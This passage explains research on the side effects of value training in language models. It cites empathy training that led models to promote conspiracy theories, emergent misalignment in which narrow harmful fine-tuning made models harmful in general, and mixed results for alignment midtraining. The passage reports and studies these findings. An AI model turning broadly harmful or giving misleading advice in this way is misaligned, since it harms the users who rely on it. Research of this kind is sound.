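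A developer therefore can't tell from the wording of a list of values how training on one will affect the others. Looking inside the model helps but leaves most of the variation unexplained. These correlations measure how predictable the side effects are, not how large they are, and small side effects would matter little even if nobody could predict them.

Some side effects are clearly harmful. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give problematic advice. That is worrying for Tom, who might well give a thumbs-up to a more empathetic chatbot. But they also cite work in which training on a few good traits improved behaviour across many different tests.

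The values in a set also affect one another. The researchers trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values, then tried to make each version act against its values by inserting a message that contradicted them. The versions acted on their values more consistently when the six had similar patterns of internal activity. The correlation was 0.43, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.12 for similarity between the values' written descriptions.

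*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation for broad side effects. It studies models that become harmful in general after training on one narrow kind of harmful answer. The models could learn to be harmful only in that narrow area, but they needed an extra penalty to do so. General harmfulness fitted the training data better and was more stable. If good behaviour worked the same way, a few examples of kindness might teach a model to be kind in general.

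The evidence for this argument is mixed so far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model's behaviour by training it on documents about well-behaved AI systems. The training changed the model's behaviour in tests similar to those documents. In more realistic tests, where the model chatted with users or carried out tasks, it scored about the same as a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI. OpenAI calls these early negative results and still hopes that other versions of the method will work better.
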